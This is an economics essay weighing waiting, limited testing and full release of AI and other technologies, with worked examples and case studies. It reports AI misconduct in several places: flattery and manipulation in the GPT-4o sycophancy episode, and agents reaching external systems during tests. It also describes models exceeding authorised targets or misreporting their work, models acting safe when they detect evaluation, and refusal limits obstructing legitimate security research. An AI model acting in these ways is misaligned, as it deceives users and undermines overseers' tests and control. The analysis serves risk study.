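If every policy were equally likely to find the harm, waiting would be best because it exposes nobody. The other policies have to reveal more to make up for their first-period losses. A reversible test on a fifth of the population has an expected loss of 0.04, so it beats waiting only if it is about 5 percentage points more likely than the study to find an existing harm. A reversible full release has an expected loss of 0.20, so it must be about 25 points more likely than the study to find it.

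None of these economists estimates the chances for AI, so the best evidence comes from statistics, older research on land use, and products whose makers had missed their harms.

### The dispute over wild land

Environmental economists debated the same question in the 1980s. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information about the value of wild land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built on it. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, found that their conclusions change if people can learn only by developing some of the land. Miller and Lad (1984) made the same point independently in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Fisher and Michael Hanemann replied to both papers in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985).

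Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann showed in their reply that he had calculated the net gain from preserving the land instead of the value of the information, which cannot be negative.

They agreed with Freeman that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing, and they thought this point needed no algebra. But they wanted to know how often that condition holds, and how much development it takes to learn anything.

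They accepted that an oil company might have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there was enough oil to sell, but they thought this was unusual. In most decisions where economists had applied quasi-option value, the main uncertainty was about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, which people usually resolve through research. For example, biologists can study plants' medicinal properties without anyone clearing the land. A plan to build may prompt such research, but the information still comes from the research.

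Freeman had assumed that any amount of development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann answered that the right policy depends on the "information production function", and above all on how quickly its returns diminish. If returns diminish less sharply than Freeman assumed, an intermediate amount of development may be best. Guerreiro and colleagues' α and κ describe a function of this kind.

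Freeman's objection is stronger for AI than for land. An exploratory well reveals a benefit, the oil, but the environmental harm has to be researched separately. Using an AI system can reveal the harm itself. But Graham-Tomasi points out that in many circumstances people learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the case for holding back. A biologist can study a rainforest only while it is standing. Similarly, researchers need people who have not adopted a technology to compare with those who have.

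### How many users it takes

The simplest kind of harm strikes users at random and is easy to recognise. If it strikes one user in 10,000, the chance that a test on n users includes at least one victim is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

This chance is about 10 percent for 1,000 users and 95 percent for 30,000. The next table applies these chances to the planner at p = 0.3, who releases the technology only if a clean test lowers the probability of harm below 0.25.

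| Test users | Chance that an existing harm appears | Probability of harm after a clean test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.59 |

*Running example with a harm that strikes one user in 10,000 (own arithmetic; leaves out the expected loss during the test, which is negligible if the population is in the millions).*

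The chance of finding a harm like this depends on the number of test users, not their share of the population. In a country with 100 million potential users, 30,000 people are 0.03 percent of possible use. Under Gans's formula, they would have a 0.03 percent chance of revealing the harm, when the true chance is 95 percent. This supports Guerreiro and colleagues on the value of limited tests. It doesn't support their assumption that the first users are the most informative, since each of the first thousand adds almost the same chance of discovery, and a test on a handful of people would reveal almost nothing.

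These figures also assume that people will suspect the technology after it harms one person. If nobody suspects it until three people have been harmed, a test on 30,000 users has only a 58 percent chance of revealing the harm, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 63,000 users.

A harm that looks like a common problem is much harder to find. Suppose 10 percent of people suffer from depression anyway, and a technology causes one extra case per 10,000 users. Researchers would have to compare about 140 million users with as many non-users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 100 million users, the technology would cause 10,000 cases of depression that such a comparison could not reliably detect. If it instead raised the rate from 10 to 11 percent, about 15,000 people in each group would be enough (own arithmetic).

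### When a small trial is worth nothing

The test on 1,000 users is worth nothing to the planner at p = 0.3, an instance of Radner and Stiglitz's result that a small amount of information can be worth almost nothing. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions behind this result. The probabilities of the possible signals and the best decision must both change smoothly as information increases from nothing. A weak signal then barely changes the decision, and a tiny change to an already optimal decision gains almost nothing. In the running example, the planner can only allow or forbid use, so the decision doesn't change until the evidence is strong enough.

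When the first units of information are worthless, later units must be worth more, at least for a while. Chade and Schlee report that people in this position will not buy small quantities of information and will tend to specialise in producing it. For example, two independent studies might each have a 15 percent chance of finding a harm that exists. At p = 0.3, either study alone is worth nothing, so a regulator who judged them separately would fund neither. Together they would have a 28 percent chance of finding the harm and be worth 0.04 (own arithmetic).

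Larger samples do not always have diminishing returns either. Measuring information by the number of observations brings several well-known models closer to diminishing returns, but Chade and Schlee construct a simple example in which each further observation is worth more than the last.

The theorem does not apply when the planner is undecided beforehand, as at p = 0.25, because the slightest news can then tip the decision. Nor does it apply to a rare but conclusive signal, which changes beliefs greatly when it arrives. An alarm in Gans's model is such a signal, but a small chance of hearing one before release is valuable only to a planner who would otherwise go ahead.

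### Harm that surfaces late

More users do not help reveal a harm if it takes years to appear. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies this problem with pandemics and climate change in mind. In the model, a planner controls a stock, such as the number of infected people or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. If the stock passes an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that strikes after a random delay. Until the catastrophe strikes, the planner cannot tell whether it has been triggered. For a new technology, the stock could be the scale of use.

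Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier expansion has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has struck so far. Call it ℓ, and let 1/λ be the average delay. If the stock rises no further, their equations imply that

dℓ/dt = −λℓ(1 − ℓ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the belief about a harmful technology follows the same equation, but the clock runs even if nobody uses the technology, so years without harm reassure the planner even when there are no users. In Liski and Salanié's model, the clock for each level of the stock starts when the stock first reaches that level, so those years would reveal nothing about a scale that nobody had tried.

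After an expansion, confidence that it was safe also grows slowly, even if no harm appears. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an expansion has triggered a harm with an average delay of five years. One year without visible harm lowers that chance to 17 percent, five years to 8 percent and ten to 3 percent (own arithmetic). The planner should therefore worry more about a recent, rapid increase in use than about the same increase long ago.

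A fast-growing product can look safe simply because most of its users joined recently. Suppose a product injures some of its users when they join, the injuries take five years on average to show, and nobody leaves. If the number of users doubles every year, only about 22 percent of the injuries among current users are visible. If it doubles every three months, about 7 percent are. These shares stay the same while the growth continues, however many users there are (own arithmetic).

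What the planner should do about a possible hidden harm depends on whether cutting back would still help. If the catastrophe would be almost as bad at a smaller scale, Liski and Salanié find that the planner should keep expanding up to a limit, and that the limit is higher when the legacy is larger. They call this fatalism, since the planner takes the benefits while they last. Expansion stops where

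gain from slightly more use = λ/(λ + ρ) × [(1 − ℓ)hD + ℓD′].

Here ρ is the discount rate, D is the damage, and h is the chance that slightly more use would trigger a catastrophe if earlier use has not. D′ is the extra damage that slightly more use would cause if earlier use has already triggered a catastrophe. The legacy ℓ sets the weights on these two dangers. The factor λ/(λ + ρ) discounts the damage for the delay. At a discount rate of 4 percent, it is 0.83 for an average delay of five years and 0.56 for twenty. A slower harm therefore counts for less in the planner's decision, and it is also harder to discover.

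If the damage depends heavily on the scale of use when the catastrophe happens, and the legacy is large enough, the planner should cut back sharply, wait, and later expand to the old level or beyond. The larger the legacy, the deeper this cut should be, but the long-run scale stays the same. In this model, a pause can therefore be worthwhile after an expansion, when the effects of recent use may still be to come, but it reveals nothing before anyone has used the technology.

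### Drugs after approval

Drug companies test their products on people for years before selling them, and regulators keep records of the problems that emerge later. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of treatments for acute injuries, cites several studies of those records. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. The most common action was a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. An earlier study found that half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and estimated that a drug had a 20 percent chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years.

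Later problems were even more common among cancer drugs that reached the market quickly. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new drugs that received accelerated approval from the US Food and Drug Administration between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), and the first action came after a median of 2.2 years.

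A larger trial would have revealed some of these problems sooner. About three in four trials with 3,000 patients would miss a reaction that strikes one patient in 10,000. For reactions that take a long time to appear, only a longer trial would have helped. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, accelerated routes to approval often rely on fewer and shorter trials, and studies have linked faster approval to more safety problems afterwards. The drugs themselves may partly explain that link, since regulators tend to hurry drugs for serious illnesses, where they may accept more risk from the start. If no patients had taken the drug during a period of waiting, researchers would have had only laboratory and animal studies to learn from.

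The records also give a rough idea of how fast wide use reveals harm. If harms are discovered at a constant rate, as the models assume, finding half of them within seven years means finding about 10 percent of the remaining ones each year. This is twice the rate that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for their example, but patients had to take the drugs for the harms to be discovered. The 10 percent estimate is probably too high, because the study could count only the warnings that had appeared by the time it ended.

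These figures show that trials miss many harms, but not how often regulators approve a drug that they should have kept off the market. Only 2 of the 52 cancer drugs left the market for safety reasons. In the other cases the new information changed how doctors should use the drug, a response that the running example leaves out because its planner can only continue or stop. The figures also don't give a value for s, the share of harmful technologies that a test catches, because the studies begin with drugs that passed their trials and leave out those that the trials stopped.

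### Facebook's spread through American colleges

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in 2004, then to one group of colleges after another, and to the general public in 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this sequence as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They used student health surveys from those years to compare changes at colleges that had just gained Facebook with changes at colleges still without it. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, and more of them reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

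Keeping Facebook closed for another year would probably have revealed little. "Social Media and Mental Health" suggests that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which depends on their fellow students using the network too. A faster opening would have made the harm harder to measure. The results came out some sixteen years after the rollout, but the students had already answered the surveys, so someone who compared the colleges at the time could have found the harm much sooner. Facebook expanded in steps, but no step depended on evidence about students' health from the one before.

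If Facebook had opened to every college on the same day, researchers could not have made this comparison. They could have compared students before and after, but many other things change from one year to the next. When a share x of comparable groups has a technology, the precision of comparing them with the rest is proportional to x(1 − x). It is greatest when half the groups have the technology and falls to zero when all of them do.

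A company with hundreds of millions of users can avoid most of this problem by keeping 1 percent of them on the old version. This works for harm to the users themselves but not for external harm, because the people left on the old version suffer that too. Researchers studying external harm must instead compare whole colleges, towns or countries, and there are far fewer of those.

Gans finds that a partial release is never best if the planner can reverse it. This depends on his assumption that the last users to join add as much evidence as the first. Suppose instead, as a rough illustration, that the chance of discovering a harm is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of possible use. Discovery is then certain at half of possible use and impossible at full use. At p = 0.2, the best reversible release covers about 55 percent of possible use and is worth 0.82, compared with 0.38 for full release.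 At p = 0.3, it covers about 47 percent and is worth 0.53 (own arithmetic).

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday the company had seen enough to start undoing it.

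OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

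A larger trial would not have solved the problem. OpenAI could easily have found more test users, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the trial used ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use to measure what people liked, and people often like flattery. A bigger trial would have measured their approval more precisely and made the company more confident in a bad update. The same kind of data had also helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in a post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

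Waiting would have helped only if someone had used the time to build a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since added one to its release process. OpenAI might also have needed to test the whole update together, because it initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

The best warning before release came from a few people who paid close attention. Suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of harmful updates and 30 percent of harmless ones. Their unease about an update would then raise its estimated probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.33, above the 0.25 threshold in the running example. If users like harmful and harmless updates equally often, their approval should not change the estimate (own arithmetic). Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rates, and testers may have had similar doubts about many updates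 that turned out well. OpenAI now says it will block a release on such judgements even when user trials look good.

Wide use then exposed the sycophancy within two days, and the case for release depends on problems being found this quickly. But sycophancy is visible in a single conversation. OpenAI also lists emotional over-reliance as a risk of this behaviour, and two days of monitoring would reveal much less about a habit that takes months to form.

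## Whether a release can be contained and withdrawn

Evidence of harm is useful only if someone can still act on it. That depends on whether a company can end people's access to the technology, whether anyone can repair the harm already done, and whether a test on a few people stays within its limits. The models mostly reduce these three conditions to whether the planner can reverse a release, but an AI system may do well on one and badly on another.

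### Ending access

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

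The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

This is good evidence that a company can end access to a hosted model, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone to comply with an order that covered only foreign nationals. The withdrawal may also have had a limited effect on what people could do with AI. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws that other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but in general, switching off one model does little if competing models can do the same work.

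A developer that publishes a model's files can no longer contain or withdraw the model. It can stop distributing the files or publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old version can keep running it.

Users' habits can also make a hosted model hard to withdraw. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users objected, and some said they had grown attached to the older model's manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and it did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI was upgrading a product, not responding to a discovered harm, and users might have accepted the loss more readily if they had been told the model was dangerous. Still, a product is probably harder to withdraw the longer people have used it. GPT-4o had been available for over a year, whereas the flattering update that OpenAI undid in April 2025 had lasted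 only days.

The models discussed so far don't account for a technology becoming harder to withdraw the longer it is used. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the chance that a sector gets stuck with the technology is the same whether it adopted it last month or twenty years ago. If that chance grew with time, a short trial would be easier to end than a long one, but it would also reveal less about harms that take time to appear.

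If a release can be only partly withdrawn, a limited test can be better than a full release. In the running example with p = 0.2, suppose that use is certain to reveal the harm but that a share η of users carry on anyway. A full release is then worth 0.92 − 0.54η and a test on 20 percent is worth 0.76 − 0.11η, so the full release is better only if fewer than about 37 percent of users would carry on (own arithmetic).

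### Harm that remains after use ends

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that once a developer withdraws an algorithm, it has no effect in the second period. This is reasonable for some harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, because switching the chatbot off prevents any more. It is less reasonable for a stolen medical record, because withdrawing the algorithm does not undo the theft.

Lost skills may fall somewhere between reversible and irreversible harm. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, which suggests that relying on language models may impair memory and mental engagement in the long run. If a school removed the model, pupils who had lost the habit of writing for themselves would not recover it immediately, though they could presumably learn again.

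Knowledge is the hardest thing to withdraw. Someone who has used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software can still exploit the flaw after losing access to the model. The bank can make that knowledge useless by fixing its software, but there may be no such remedy for knowledge of how to make a weapon.

Suppose that in the running example, the damage from first-period use continues at full strength for another period, even if the planner ends all use. The table compares a full release with a 20 percent test. Either would certainly reveal the harm if it exists.

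| | Full release | 20% test |
|---|---|---|
| Access can be ended, damage stops with use | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Access can be ended, damage lasts another period | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Access cannot be ended, damage stops with use | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Access cannot be ended, damage lasts another period | −0.34 | 0.51 |

*Running example at p = 0.2 (own arithmetic).*

Being able to end access adds 0.54 to the value of a full release, whether or not the damage lasts. But lasting damage subtracts 0.72, so a technology that the planner can switch off may still be worse than one they cannot, if only the first does lasting damage. In this example, people who are locked in still get the benefit of 1, whereas lasting damage brings no benefit.

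### When irreversibility argues for less use now

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that irreversibility can justify holding back when more information is coming. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how far this result extends. He compared decision-makers who hold the same beliefs today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. The information arrives over time regardless of what they do.

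In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave any part of a stretch of farmland for highways and can pave more later, but can't turn a highway back into a farm. Suppose one more acre of farmland is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 more or 10 less than the same acre of road. If the planner will learn nothing, leaving the acre unpaved has no expected advantage later. If the planner will learn which is true, they can keep the acre as farmland when it is worth 10 more and pave it otherwise, so leaving it unpaved now has an expected later advantage of 5 (own arithmetic). In this model, the prospect of better information therefore never leads the planner to pave more today. That prospect makes no difference if the planner would make the same later choice about the last acre whatever they learned.

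The opposite can happen when an early commitment makes later choices more valuable. Epstein describes a firm that must order equipment before it knows the price of its product, but hires workers later, when it knows more. Suppose a bakery orders K units of ovens and hires L workers to produce K^(1/4) × L^(1/2) loaves. Each unit of ovens or labour costs 1, and a loaf will sell for either 2 or 6, with equal probability. If the bakery must hire before it learns the price, it should order 4 units of ovens. If it can hire after learning the price, it should order 6.25 (own arithmetic), because it can hire many workers when the price is high and few when it is low, which makes the ovens more useful on average.

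The bakery cares only about expected profit, so a taste for risk does not explain its larger order. The result does not hold for every firm. If ovens could easily replace bakers, the bakery would order fewer ovens and leave more of the decision until it knew the price.

For AI, the equivalent of the ovens might be a company's data centre, running a model whose functions the company can switch on and off. Better evidence about which functions are safe could justify building a larger data centre. Publishing the model's files is more like paving, because it removes choices without making any of the remaining ones more valuable.

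### Why the answer can depend on preferences

Spending money is irreversible, yet the prospect of better information can lead people to spend more today, depending on their preferences. Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three periods. Savings earn nothing between the first and second periods. Between the second and third, they either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability.

Information about that investment makes saved money more useful, because the saver can learn whether the investment will pay before deciding how much to invest. But the information also makes the saver better off on average, which is a reason to spend more now. Epstein shows that the first effect is stronger when relative risk aversion is below 1, and the second when it is above 1. Relative risk aversion measures how fast an extra unit of money loses its value to people as they get richer.

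| Relative risk aversion | Spent today, no information coming | Spent today, full information coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |

*Spending out of 100 in a version of Epstein's savings problem (own arithmetic).*

A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised. It also finds that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings problem, high risk aversion and this reluctance go together.

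The same conflict that arises in saving also arises in Gollier and colleagues' model of a substance that may be toxic. Society can stop using the substance at any time, but most of what it has already used remains in the environment and can still do damage. The substance is like a technology that people can switch off but whose effects they cannot repair.

Better research raises expected future consumption, because society can use the substance freely if the results are reassuring. This gives society less reason to make sacrifices today. The precautionary effect gives society more reason to make them, but it outweighs the first effect only when prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

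Gollier and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with a simulation. Nine tenths of first-period use remains toxic, and research ranges from useless to fairly informative. With a risk-aversion parameter of 0.5, the prospect of the best research lowers first-period use from 10 to 4. If society also can't remove any of the accumulated substance, use falls below 2. With a parameter of 2, the prospect of better research raises first-period use when society can remove the substance. When society can't, the two effects conflict, and first-period use sometimes falls and sometimes rises as the research gets better.

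Researchers do not agree on the right value for the parameter. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of around 30. For most other forms of preference, the answer also depends on the exact risk, so nobody can determine it by studying people's attitudes alone.

The planner in the running example avoids this problem because it is risk-neutral. If information comes from a laboratory, lasting damage counts against first-period use by the same amount whatever the laboratory finds. At p = 0.2, first-period use is no longer worthwhile once more than 28 percent of the damage carries over to the second period (own arithmetic). This reason for caution is the same with or without the prospect of research, which strengthens the case for waiting only if the planner could not end use after bad news.

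Caution can also be hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad in which early precaution is less attractive because society cannot quickly undo its investment in pollution control. A ban on a technology might similarly outlast the doubts that led to it. In the running example, waiting for a perfect study is worth 0.72 if the planner can lift the ban after a clean result. If there is more than a 47 percent chance that the ban will stay in place anyway, even a permanent release is better than waiting (own arithmetic).

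### GPT-2: publishing a model in four sizes

OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example of a staged release, and every stage was irreversible. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a small version first and larger ones later.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
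| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with university researchers. When it published the largest version, it said that people found the text slightly more credible than the previous version's, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's output, but it did not consider the detector reliable enough to use alone.

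This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, with model size as the scale. But OpenAI did not fully control the cap. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's restraint could therefore delay wide access by only a few months.

The apparent lack of misuse in the earlier stages is also hard to interpret as evidence of safety. Misuse may have gone unnoticed, since text carries no mark of the model that wrote it, and the smaller versions may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published the largest version in February, so we can't tell from the record whether staging prevented any harm. The same is true of every release described below.

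### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of what it could do to other people's software. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programme for the selected organisations was called Project Glasswing.

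The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. All had to meet its security requirements first.

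Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of a beta test, but it only partly fits that description. Anthropic's stated purpose was to give defenders a head start, and the company had already concluded that the model was too dangerous to release widely without better safeguards. It also chose partners who had strong reasons to use the model responsibly. Observing them could show how many flaws the model would find and how quickly people could fix them, but it could show little about how often criminals would misuse the model, which is what a planner deciding on general release would most want to know.

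In the running example, a test on trusted users may be unlikely to reveal the harm even if the group is large. If none of those users would ever attack anyone, a test that reveals no misuse should not lower the estimated probability of misuse. The test may still be worthwhile, because the users benefit and because fixing flaws lowers d.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Ten days later Fable 5 was already in wide use. The evidence Anthropic cited in defence of the wider release came mainly from weeks of laboratory testing, in which its own staff, outside organisations and two governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

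The company then continued to offer two kinds of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos. This stages the release by function as well as by number of users. It is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to begin where damage is lowest than to a uniform cap on use.

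Even perfect containment of one company's model restricts a capability only until other companies develop it. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of similar power within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

### GPT-6 Astra and the version that OpenAI held back

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On 3 September 2026 it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers received the strongest cybersecurity functions. Astra was the first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "critical", meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that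 the standard version refused advanced cybersecurity tasks and that OpenAI expected to widen access for defenders later.

A first stage lasting a few days can expose faults that users notice at once, but it reveals little about harms that take months to come to light, such as crimes or effects on habits and jobs. For those harms, the limits on Astra's functions mattered more than the order in which customers received it.

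In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release after poor test results. Outsiders seldom learn of cases where developers release models despite such results, so it's unclear how often that happens.

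Each update to a technology partly resets the probability of harm, because a good record for one version is weak evidence about the next. Treating a technology as one thing that people gradually learn about overlooks this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. Within weeks, OpenAI judged Astra's successor inadequate at staying within its authority.

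OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, with tighter limits on cybersecurity work because the new model was better at attacking software. In one internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the limits obstruct some legitimate research and make the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

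A company can therefore withdraw a function while leaving the rest of a model in use, an option missing from the running example. But the model still has the blocked function, so the block has to withstand people who try to get around it. Infobae reports that in early tests the GPT-6.2 models resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI then adjusted their refusals.

Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models. The companies chose the tests, ran many of them and decided what to publish. An outside body could check their claims about misuse and software flaws, but nobody can check their claims about what would have happened under another release plan.

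### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, reached external computer systems while their developers were testing them. Bloomberg reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents, and that OpenAI paused training its most capable systems. OpenAI resumed only after cutting off their internet access. These incidents contradicted the running example's assumptions that waiting for a laboratory study exposes nobody and that a contained test exposes only its users.

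The people affected had not agreed to take part in a test, and some of the models had not been released to anyone. So studying a dangerous technology can harm people outside the study even when x, the share of possible use, is zero.

Let e be the chance that a harmful technology escapes from the test and does as much damage as a full period of general use. At p = 0.3, this risk reduces the value of a reversible test on 20 percent of possible use from 0.59 to 0.59 − 0.96e. If e is above one in six, the planner would do better to release the technology to everyone for a period. At one in six, the test has an expected damage of 0.40 and a benefit of 0.20 in the first period, so its expected loss is 0.20, the same as that of a full release. A perfect laboratory study loses value faster, from 0.63 to 0.63 − 1.2e, because it exposes no users and so all the damage from an escape is additional (own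 arithmetic).

The planner who most needs a test also stands to lose the most from an escape. For a planner who is 90 percent sure of harm, the tiny test that Guerreiro and colleagues' formula recommends gains only 0.004, so a chance of escape above about one in 900 would make the test worse than a ban (own arithmetic).

These figures assume that an escape does a full period's damage, and the incidents of 2026 may have done far less. Developers can also lower e. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitor that can stop a model's tasks, according to Infobae. But developers can't observe how a model would behave with internet access while it is isolated, so the safest test may miss the harm that the planner is looking for.

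A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a harmful model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that the model may have failed to recognise the test. Suppose a test finds an existing harm 80 percent of the time when the model does not recognise it, but a harmful model recognises half of all tests. The chance of detection is then 40 percent. At p = 0.3, a clean result lowers the probability of harm to 0.20, whereas a planner who ignored the problem would calculate 0.08 (own arithmetic).

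## What delay costs and what the time gained can buy

While a society waits for evidence, it loses the technology's benefits and suffers any harm the technology would have prevented. Some of these losses are permanent, because a later release cannot help someone who has already died for lack of a treatment.

In the running example at p = 0.2, waiting one period for a perfect study is worth 0.72 and a permanent release is worth 0.38. This ranking depends on the assumed benefit, b, of 1 per period. If the technology also prevented accidents and this raised b to 1.29, the two choices would be equally good. At b = 2, release would be worth 2.28 and waiting 1.44 (own arithmetic).

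### Precaution that is hard to undo

Holding a technology back can also require spending that nobody can recover. Charles Kolstad's 1996 work on greenhouse gases accounts for irreversibility in both emissions and spending. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours cutting them before anyone knows how much damage they do. Money spent on pollution controls is hard to recover, which favours waiting to install them. The persistence of emissions affects today's choice only if bad news might later make society wish it could remove them from the air.

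Suppose a technology with p = 0.2 is already in permanent use, and a safeguard would prevent all its damage for a one-off cost. A planner who will never learn more should install the safeguard if it costs less than 1.52, the expected damage over both periods, but one who will learn next period whether the technology is harmful should install it now only if it costs less than about 0.98 (own arithmetic). If the cost is between those two figures, the prospect of information is a reason to take less precaution today.

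### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

The harm from delay is easiest to measure where a technology might save lives. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* reports that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who wrote the paper, all work for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people would buy the cars and how fast the cars would improve. In most scenarios, early release saved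 more lives in the short term. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to over half a million more.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years from release until they drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
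| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

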